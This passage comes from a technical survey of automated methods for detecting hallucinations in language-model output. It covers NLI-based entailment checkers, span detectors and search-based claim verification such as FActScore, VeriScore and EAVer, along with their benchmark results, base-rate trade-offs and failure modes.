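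Summaries, answers drawn from supplied documents and replies based on a database lookup all come with a source of this kind. When there is no source, the checker has to find evidence first, as the next section describes.

### From sentence pairs to documents

An NLI model returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, but developers have mostly trained such models on pairs of single sentences, whereas a source can have dozens. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary, whose last sentence the document doesn't support. With the whole document as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis, an NLI model returned an entailment probability of 0.91. Comparing the sentences pair by pair gave these entailment probabilities:

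| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

One supporting sentence is enough, so the checker keeps the highest value in each column. The average of these values, 0.67, is the score of the whole summary. For document sentences d and n summary sentences sⱼ:

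score = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d P(d entails sⱼ)

The average works for ranking summaries, but it can hide a single error in a longer text. If nine sentences scored 0.98 and a tenth scored 0.04, the average would be 0.89. A system that flags or removes individual claims should use each sentence's maximum score instead of the average.

Splitting the source can also separate sentences that support a claim only when read together. If one sentence of the register introduces Mara Lindqvist and the next reads "She was born in Gävle in 1886", neither sentence alone entails that Mara Lindqvist was born in 1886. Larger blocks of text reduce this problem, but then the NLI model has to handle longer premises.

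### Unsupported or contradicted

A strict filter keeps only the claims that the source entails, while a lenient one removes only those that the source contradicts. Suppose the model adds that Lindqvist studied in Stockholm, but the register has nothing about her education. The strict filter removes the claim even if it is true, and the lenient one keeps it even if the model made it up.

Summarization researchers usually choose the strict rule, because a summary should contain only what is in the article. Laban and colleagues call a summary with correct outside information "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as an error. *MiniCheck* (2024) merges contradiction and neutral into one label, "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in its test data. A lenient filter, which flags only contradictions, would have missed most of the errors there. The choice is harder for open questions,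 because a supplied document seldom contains everything that belongs in a good answer.

### Reranking summaries by entailment

The first attempt to improve summaries this way mostly failed. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers check 100 news summaries from each of three systems. The workers found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them, respectively. The researchers then had the third system produce several summaries of each article, scored each summary with the formula above, and returned the highest-scoring one.

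The experiment began with 200 articles and five alternative summaries of each. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the ranking determined whether the top one was correct. The table shows how often the top summary was wrong for those 107 articles.

| Ranking by | Top summary incorrect |
|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | 42.1% |
| Random order | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% |
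| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

The last five rows are NLI models, and two of them made the summaries worse. For the final test, on 100 other articles, Falke and colleagues used ESIM because their BERT model wasn't ready yet. ESIM chose among 100 alternatives per article, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. It replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct ones with incorrect ones. A difference that small could be chance, but the test showed no sign of a benefit. We can't tell from this test whether BERT would have done better.

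To find out why, they collected 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence about the same content. ESIM scored the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one in 32.4% of cases, and BERT did so in 35.9%. People chose the incorrect sentence in 16.1% of cases.

In one example, the source reported that the house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary read that the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave this an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably because nearly all its words occur in the source and NLI models are known to rely on such overlap. Falke and colleagues also suspected that the models' training text was too different from news.

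### Later results on the same pairs

The 373 pairs became a standard test. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, split each summary sentence into the grammatical links between its words and judged whether the source supported each link. The sentence's score is the average of its links' scores. In the Fraser example, the error is in the link between "built" and "inspection". Question-answering checks instead generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers.

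| Method | Correct sentence ranked higher |
|---|---|
| ESIM trained on NLI | 67.6% |
| Question-answering check | 72.1% |
| BERT trained on NLI, 2020 version | 72.3% |
| ELECTRA trained on NLI | 82.0% |
| Dependency-level entailment | 83.6% |
| People | 83.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on long passages | 86.6% |

Much of the improvement came from better language networks, since ELECTRA did nearly as well with ordinary NLI training. But when Goyal and Durrett trained both kinds of checker on 42,000 examples each, judging links beat judging sentences by 78.5% to 68.8%. The link scores also show where an error is, but they were less reliable for synonyms and can't show that a summary has left out something important.

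Each of these pairs has a single source sentence, so the test doesn't show how a checker performs on a whole article. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tested that. Premises in MultiNLI, a common training set, average 22 words, while the articles that Falke and colleagues used average 738. A RoBERTa network trained on MultiNLI got 81.8% of the sentence pairs right. Given full articles, it put a correct summary first only 49.5% of the time, no better than a random order.

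Splitting the articles into sentences raised this to 66.4%. Mishra and colleagues then trained the same network on reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset, which they had rewritten as premises and hypotheses. These premises average 271 words. The new model reached 75.7% on unsplit articles and 86.6% on the sentence pairs (last row of the table).

Short training premises were therefore part of the problem, but probably not all of it. RACE differs from MultiNLI in more than length, and a model trained on another dataset with premises nearly as long (252 words) reached only 67.2%. In the original experiment, BERT had picked a correct summary 72.0% of the time (a 28.0% error rate) by comparing single sentences. RACE training improved on that by about four articles out of 107.

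A later paper, *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), describes a system that reranks partial summaries by entailment as it generates them. It reports better results than ordinary beam search on two news datasets.

### Checkers built for the purpose

In SummaC, Laban and colleagues changed how they applied existing NLI models, comparing pairs of sentences instead of whole texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it catches. Guessing scores 50% however common errors are. Across six datasets of news summaries, a model trained on MultiNLI scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on pairs of sentences. With a second training set, VitaminC, it scored 72.1% on both, so better training data largely removed the need to split texts into sentences.

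The best version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores in a column, so a single extreme value affects it less. It reached 74.4%, against 69.4% for the best question-answering method. A version that used only contradiction probabilities reached 72.5%, although the datasets also counted unsupported additions as errors. The models may give high contradiction scores to claims that are merely unsupported. If so, a lenient filter meant to remove only contradicted claims would also remove some unsupported ones.

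AlignScore (2023) is a single network trained on a wider range of data, drawn from seven tasks including NLI, question answering and paraphrase, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, long enough to hold several related sentences. For each sentence of the output, it keeps the score of the best-matching chunk, then averages these scores.

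MiniCheck's developers instead wrote training examples that require combining sentences. Starting from a claim, they had GPT-4 do the following:

1. Write two sentences for each fact in the claim that support the fact only when taken together.
2. Write a document that contains all these sentences in other words.
3. Write a second document that omits one of them, so that the claim is no longer supported.

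The checker thus learned from similar documents with opposite labels. Training it took about 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind, plus 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset, whereas AlignScore's training used 4.7 million.

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combined ten datasets of human-labeled claims. MiniCheck's best model, with 770 million parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4% for AlignScore and 67.9% for the untrained version of SummaC. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting claims into atomic facts before checking them raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Splitting can still help locate an error within a sentence.

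Scores have risen slowly since 2024. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B, 77.4% for a larger MiniCheck and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026 the top published score was 79.45%, from nimble-v4-max, one of a new group of models that answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. These later figures include an eleventh dataset on which checkers score above their average, so the gain is smaller than it looks.

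In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.51% for a system they sell. The 95% confidence interval is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the system is level with nimble-v4-max. Two inexpensive models check every claim, and a third, general-purpose model also checks it unless both find it supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0% and the third model alone scored 79.6%, which is also no clear difference. The main advantage of combining the models is a record of which model found which problem.

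### Marking the unsupported words

A span detector marks the unsupported words in an answer instead of returning one verdict per claim. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reads the source, question and answer together and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. Its training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model outputs in which people had marked the hallucinated words.

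LettuceDetect's larger version has 396 million parameters and processes 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics card. It scored an F1 of 79.2% at detecting whether an answer contained any hallucination, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt and 83.9% for a fine-tuned model about twenty times its size. It did much worse at locating the hallucinated passages within an answer, with an F1 of 58.9%. On news summaries, its F1 was only 59.7% for whole answers and 44.6% for locating hallucinated passages.

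HaluGate builds on this design. vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, presented it in December 2025 for models that call tools such as databases. In the announcement's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, and the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles such a case in three steps:

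1. A classifier decides whether the prompt asks for facts at all. A request for a poem skips the remaining steps.
2. A token classifier compares the answer with the tool's output and marks suspicious spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An NLI model compares each span with the tool's output. A contradiction counts as an error, a neutral span as unverifiable, and an entailed span as a false alarm, which the system discards.

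The developers added the NLI step because the token classifier wasn't good enough alone. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations and a third of its flags were false, giving an F1 of 59%. It also couldn't distinguish contradictions from additions. When the developers trained a single classifier to do everything with five labels, F1 fell to 21.7%.

The NLI model can discard false flags but can't catch the hallucinations that the token classifier missed. LettuceDetect's span results, 65% precision and 54% recall, closely match the figures for HaluGate's token classifier. At 54% recall, even a perfect filter would raise F1 to only about 70%. The announcement doesn't give the accuracy of the complete pipeline. Checking adds a median of 76 milliseconds, while a model takes seconds to write an answer.

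### When most claims are true

A checker can look accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. If 10 of 100 claims are false, a checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 8 false claims and 9 true ones, so only 47% of its flags are right. Deleting all 17 flagged claims lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.4% (2 of the remaining 83), but the reader loses 9 true statements.

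In general, let π be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that the checker catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

error rate after removal = (1 − r)π / ((1 − r)π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

π varies widely between models. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's contained a hallucination, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The table shows how the same imaginary checker would perform on whole answers at those rates.

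| Error rate before | Flags that are right | Error rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 51.2% | 89% | 18.9% |

As the model improves, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. The effect may be stronger in practice, because a good model's remaining errors are probably harder to catch.

Results for the RAGTruth claims in LLM-AggreFact show the same trade-off with real checkers. Of the 16,371 claims, 1,269 (7.8%) were unsupported. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson published, their full system would flag about 1,150 of the unsupported claims and about 2,280 supported ones. Removing every flagged claim would cut the share of unsupported claims to 0.9%, but only a third of the flags would be correct. One of the system's inexpensive models, used alone, would leave 1.9% unsupported, but nearly half of its flags would be correct. The full system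 has higher balanced accuracy (87.8% versus 85.8%), but a reviewer who has to read every flagged claim might prefer the single model.

Flags on whole answers are more often right, because a long answer is more likely to contain an error. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth answers, and 740 of those, or 81%, contained a hallucination. This was the best of five training runs.

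The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. The imaginary checker flags 17% of claims when 10% are false. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that real checkers are inconsistent in how they misjudge a system's overall accuracy, so a fixed correction would not solve the problem.

### Where entailment checks fail

Claim checkers can fail when the source and the claim express the same number differently. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck a document stating that water boils at 212F, and it rejected the claim that water boils at 100C. A smaller model that wrote out its reasoning accepted the claim, but its reasoning included the false statement that 100C equals 100F. On claims that require arithmetic, both models did little better than chance.

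A simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source doesn't solve this. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, such a rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Each figure is about 0.5% of its group, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel across the benchmark.

Checking other claims requires combining passages. In an example from MiniCheck's developers, one speaker in an interview reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems for their delays, and another accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A summary saying that experts disagree with the airlines about both is wrong about the weather, but no single sentence in the interview shows this. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that MiniCheck 7B did notably worse than the best large model on questions of this kind, though extra training on synthetic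 multi-step examples helped.

High benchmark scores are weak evidence that a checker can handle claims that require reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, and most explanations consisted of finding a matching passage. But they kept only the examples where the model's verdict agreed with the human label. This excluded about a fifth of the data, probably including many of the harder cases, so the benchmark may require somewhat more reasoning than their analysis suggests.

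A checker may accept a false sentence because it reuses the source's words, as in the Fraser example, or reject a true one because it words things differently. Stricter checkers are prone to rejecting true sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's system kept 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while one of its component models kept 88%. In a sample of the system's mistakes, many came from rejecting fair rewordings or rejecting claims over a trivial missing detail.

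People sometimes disagree about the right label. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and used several language models to flag doubtful labels for human review. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the claim and the article used different names, "Red Devils" and "United", for what is probably the same football club. The right label depends on whether the checker may use outside knowledge to match the names.

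Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine models. The review may have somewhat favoured large language models, because people checked only examples where at least one such model had disagreed with the label. Still, about 16% of the labels were in doubt, so a difference of a point or less between leading checkers is little evidence that one is better.

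The problem is worst for the long news articles in LLM-AggreFact, where GauntletScore has its largest lead, at 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. That result depends on 57 unsupported claims. In the sample that Seo and colleagues reviewed, 47 claims from the same source dataset were labeled "unsupported" before the review and only 21 after it.

Finally, the source can be wrong. If the register's clerk had miscopied Lindqvist's birthplace and she was actually born in Uppsala, a perfect entailment checker would flag the model's correct answer and approve Gävle. HaluGate has the same weakness because it treats whatever a tool returns as true, including an outdated record or an entry about another person with the same name. A checker can detect such mistakes only by consulting a second source.

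## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

When a question comes without a source document, the checker has to find evidence itself, on the web or in a large collection such as Wikipedia. Most systems do this in six steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Turn the claim into one or more search queries.
4. Retrieve passages.
5. Judge whether the passages support the claim.
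6. Combine the verdicts into a score or decision for the whole answer.

Suppose the model's answer about Mara Lindqvist is "She was born in 1884, in Uppsala, and designed the Orsa bridge". Step 1 produces three claims, and step 2 replaces "she" with "the engineer Mara Lindqvist". If the search finds her entry in the register, the judge will reject the year and the birthplace and accept the bridge. The register supports one of the three claims, so the answer scores 33%.

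Each step can also fail. If the checker leaves "she" in the claim, a search for "she designed the Orsa bridge" may find the bridge but can't establish whom the claim is about. A query that repeats the claim, such as "Mara Lindqvist born in Uppsala in 1884", may favour pages that contain those words, even if they are about someone else with the same name. Searching for "When was the engineer Mara Lindqvist born?" instead leaves out the suspected error.

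### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They scored a text y by the share of its atomic facts A that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σₐ 1[the source supports a]

The formula gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the text to check and Wikipedia as the source because they fit these assumptions reasonably well. Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people and found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's citations didn't indicate whether a sentence was supported, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had citations.

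Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it with a retriever and a language model as judge. Without any passages, ChatGPT estimated that 82% of InstructGPT's claims were true, almost twice the human checkers' figure. Adding retrieved passages lowered the estimate to 48%.

The best automatic version for each of the three systems came within two percentage points of the human score, but other versions that used retrieval were off by up to 17 points. Errors on individual claims can also cancel out in an average, so FActScore can estimate a system's overall accuracy well even though Fadeeva and colleagues found that its labels differed from human labels on nearly a quarter of claims.

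The formula doesn't penalise brevity, so a model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this with a measure that also rewards the number of supported claims. If S of the |C| claims have support, and K is the number expected of a good answer, then

P = S / |C|

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 5, the Lindqvist answer has P = 0.33, R = 0.2 and F1@K = 0.25. This measure has the opposite bias and favours long answers, even when the question needs only a short one.

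SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps to clarify vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. It is expensive to run. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 calls for a single claim: two to clarify it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both systems try to check everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". They also noted that Wei and colleagues had evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that reliable sources could confirm. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns during extraction. It then uses each claim as a Google query and judges the claim against up to ten results.

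Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. The test's design favoured VeriScore, because raters were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Missing evidence is not refutation

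Three annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues against the search results:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 55% |
| Contradicted | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive because the results didn't settle some part of the claim | 40% |
| Inconclusive because the results conflicted | 2.2% |

The search results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims they didn't support. VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one label, "unsupported", partly because contradictions were rare and partly because language models did worse with three labels than with two. An "unsupported" claim is therefore usually one that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the era and the tigers together, which is hardly evidence that the claim is false.

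The share of unsupported sentences that the evidence refutes depends on the texts and the evidence used. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset of 5,020 sentences from model answers whose claims people had already checked. The evidence refuted 309 of these sentences and was insufficient to judge 613, so about a third of the 922 unsupported sentences were refuted.

A claim is sometimes less likely to be true because a source omits it. If an actor's complete filmography omits a film, the actor probably wasn't in it. But a person's Wikipedia page leaves out many true facts about them. Min and colleagues' annotators counted it as an error when PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because his page doesn't mention any donations. They also rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. His own page didn't mention it, but the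 page about *Românul* did.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that extraction is right 95% of the time, retrieval finds adequate evidence 85% of the time, and judgment is right 90% of the time. If the three are independent, all of them succeed for

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.73

or 73% of claims. A perfect judge would raise this to 81%, and so would improving retrieval from 85% to 95%. For an answer with ten claims, the chance that every step succeeds for every claim is only about 4%.

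The steps are probably not independent. A little-known person is harder to identify and harder to find pages about, and claims about them are harder to judge, so the steps tend to fail on the same claims. The success rate would then be somewhat above 73% overall but much lower for claims about obscure subjects, which are also the claims models most often get wrong.

The effect of a failed search depends on how the checker treats missing evidence. At the rates above, if 100 of 1,000 claims are false, extraction gets 95 false claims and 855 true ones right. If the checker flags every claim it finds no support for, it flags about 87 of the false claims, some only because the search failed. It also flags about 201 true ones, so only 30% of its flags are right.

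If the system flags only claims that the evidence appears to refute, it catches about 73 false claims and wrongly flags about 73 true ones. Compared with also flagging claims labelled "not enough evidence", this removes 128 false alarms but misses 14 more errors. These figures optimistically assume that adequate evidence always refutes a false claim. How to handle each group is a separate decision, but a system that merges them can't treat them differently.

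### Does splitting help?

Splitting sentences into individual facts helps because a sentence often mixes truth and error. Min and colleagues found both supported and unsupported facts in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. But splitting can lose part of the meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory solidified the reputation.

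Splitting a text into claims also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose the system accepts a text only if every claim in it passes, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If these errors are independent, the system will reject 34% of entirely true texts with eight claims and 69% of those with 23.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of splitting text into claims across six test settings. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

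| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, trained to decide when to split | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| New prompt with a 405-billion-parameter model | 8.7 | 71.1 |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The methods that split text into a moderate number of claims did best. FActScore's prompt produced many overlapping or trivial claims, while DyDecomp barely split long texts. DyDecomp accepted 94% of the supported long chatbot responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. It used a different judge, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others'.

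The trained model learned first from examples generated by the 405-billion-parameter model, then from rewards for correct final verdicts and well-formed claims. When only correct verdicts were rewarded, the model split less and scored below the untrained model on a dataset it hadn't trained on. The full version had a balanced accuracy of 56% on the long chatbot responses, little better than chance.

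Magomere and colleagues also looked at the remaining mistakes. In some cases the splitter had left a complex statement whole, and the judge accepted it on evidence for only one part. In others the judge accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence, or the human label itself was debatable. They give examples but no counts, so we can't tell which problem matters most.

A more direct test compares splitting claims with leaving them whole. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part true, false or unverified and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each complete rumour was true, given different kinds of help.

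| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with predicted labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
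| Parts with predicted labels, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

Splitting clearly helped when each part came with its own evidence and a correct label. But a real checker doesn't have correct labels, and six points is a modest improvement for a model given them. With predicted labels and undivided evidence, the score fell sharply. The two rows with predicted labels come from a smaller test set, so they are best compared with each other.

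On a second dataset, of published fact-checks, splitting without labels or separate evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On a third, about COVID-19, it made no clear difference.

Akhter and colleagues also argue that a labeller does less harm by answering "unverified" than by guessing wrongly. That is plausible, but their scores don't clearly show it. With separate evidence, macro-F1 was 0.584 using a cautious labeller, slightly below the 0.596 using Qwen, which labelled more boldly. The cautious labeller also recognised only 4% of the false parts, compared with Qwen's 31%.

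These experiments used rumours and fact-checking claims, not model answers, but their results agree with the MiniCheck finding that splitting claims further barely helped GPT-4 as a judge. Splitting is most useful when it leads to better evidence for each part. If every part gets the same search results, the checker has to make more judgements and may make them less accurately.

### Fewer calls and fewer searches

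VeriScore extracts about 23 claims from a typical 14-sentence response. Extracting and checking them takes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verdicts, or about 100 seconds. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these calls with one. It uses each sentence as a search query and puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens, into a single prompt. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters then lists the claims and their labels in one pass.

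VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and their scores for individual responses have a correlation of 0.80. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label, gave 18% a different label and missed 15%. Because VeriScore's output supplied both the training and the test labels, these agreement figures measure how well VeriFastScore imitates VeriScore, not how often either system is right.

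FaStFact, also from 2025, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident about a claim. For the remaining claims, it retrieves full web pages instead of short snippets. In tests with GPT-4o-mini by Wang and colleagues, who developed a competing system, FaStFact made 4.7 searches per response, compared with 34 for VeriScore. However, its claims matched only 44% of the sentences that needed checking, on average across three benchmarks, compared with 74% for VeriScore. When they used GPT-5.1 instead, FaStFact matched 74% and VeriScore 56%, so the choice of underlying model can matter as much as the design.

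EAVer, by Zheng and colleagues, trains one model to run the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group and writes a short memo of the results, which it can reuse for other claims. Smaller models learned this procedure by imitating 1,447 worked examples, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

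Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer on two datasets. On VeriFastScore's data, EAVer had a macro-F1 of 73.4, compared with 70.6 for VeriFastScore. The second dataset, FaStFact-Bench, has human labels for 6,954 claims. The table shows the results on FaStFact-Bench, except for the number of searches, which is an average over both datasets. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it accepted |
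|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 70.7 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |

GPT-4.1 had a higher macro-F1 alone than inside any of the three older pipelines. This doesn't mean that searching is useless, because the test scores only claims worded similarly to a human-written one. Pipelines that split text differently are therefore scored on different claims, and FActScore's claims matched especially poorly. GPT-4.1 also accepted more unsupported claims alone than inside FActScore or VeriScore. EAVer has the best macro-F1 with very few searches, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims.

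ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, checks sentences whole unless they are complicated. A language model lists the entities in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects in a checkable way. If the links form a single network with no two entities more than three links apart, the system judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link in the context of the sentence. It then rewrites any unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

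Wang and colleagues scored each method by multiplying its balanced accuracy by the share of sentences that received a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck scored 52.4, SAFE 51.6 and VeriScore 47.4. With a larger Qwen model, ElementCheck scored 65.9 and VeriScore 54.1. Much of ElementCheck's advantage came from giving verdicts on more sentences. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported from unsupported sentences equally well. ElementCheck better distinguished refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, with a balanced accuracy of 57% against VeriScore's 52%.

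The second search matters more than the network. In a version of ElementCheck that treated every sentence alike, a single search with ten results caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of results lowered this share to 11%, and using passages from full web pages lowered it to 9%, probably because the extra text was mostly noise. A second search on the unresolved parts raised the share caught to 52%, but the share of supported sentences that the system accepted fell from 95% to 89%.

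Using the network to choose which sentences to examine more closely, however, was less than one point better than choosing them at random. The routing saves money, since it cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy, but a simpler rule might do nearly as well.

### Skipping the search when the model is confident

FaStFact and EAVer save searches by relying on the model's confidence, much as Varshney and colleagues did with token probabilities. This seems to work on average. When Zheng and colleagues removed EAVer's confidence rule, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per response on FaStFact-Bench, but EAVer still accepted 36% of unsupported claims and its macro-F1 fell slightly.

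But the average hides the fact that a confidence rule skips the most valuable searches, those where the model is confidently wrong. If the model that wrote "Uppsala" in all ten samples also decides whether to look it up, it will probably rate the claim as high-confidence and accept it without consulting the register, which would have refuted it. Using a different model helps only if that model hasn't learned the same error.

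On VeriFastScore's data, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence ones and 80% of low-confidence ones. Some of the apparent errors on high-confidence claims may be mistakes in VeriScore's labels. EAVer did nearly as well on low-confidence claims because it searched for evidence about them, and they often contained unusual names that made the search precise.

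Models that judge claims from memory also tend to accept too many unsupported ones. Without search or special training, Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, still accepted 42%. A system that skips searches could look up a random sample of the skipped claims to estimate how many errors it lets through. For claims about medicine, law or living people, it would be safer to search every time.

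### Outdated, conflicting and copied sources

Relevant evidence can still lead to a wrong verdict. A page that correctly named a company's chief executive in 2023 may support a false claim about who runs it now. VeriScore gives its judge each result's title, snippet and link but no separate publication date, so the judge may not detect that a page is outdated. A current page can also be misread if it mentions several dates. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page may mention both years.

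Sources can also contradict each other, or themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page with a table listing one debut-director award for the film *Kick*, while the text referred to several. A checker that retrieves only the text will accept the false claim that there were several. VeriScore treats a claim as inconclusive if some results support it and others contradict it, and ElementCheck also counts unresolved conflicts as insufficient evidence. Both rules are cautious, but neither gives more weight to reliable sources, so an error on a web page could leave a claim inconclusive even when an official register confirms or refutes it.

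Copied errors are harder to detect because the sources agree. Suppose a local history website mistakenly gives Lindqvist's birthplace as Uppsala, four other sites copy it, and the register isn't online. The search returns five pages that support the claim and none that contradict it, so the checker accepts it, even though the five pages are only one piece of evidence. The model may even have learned "Uppsala" from the same pages, in which case their agreement with its answer doesn't confirm it. The checker needs an independent source, such as the register or a parish record, rather than more copies.

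## Removing, rewriting or withholding flagged claims

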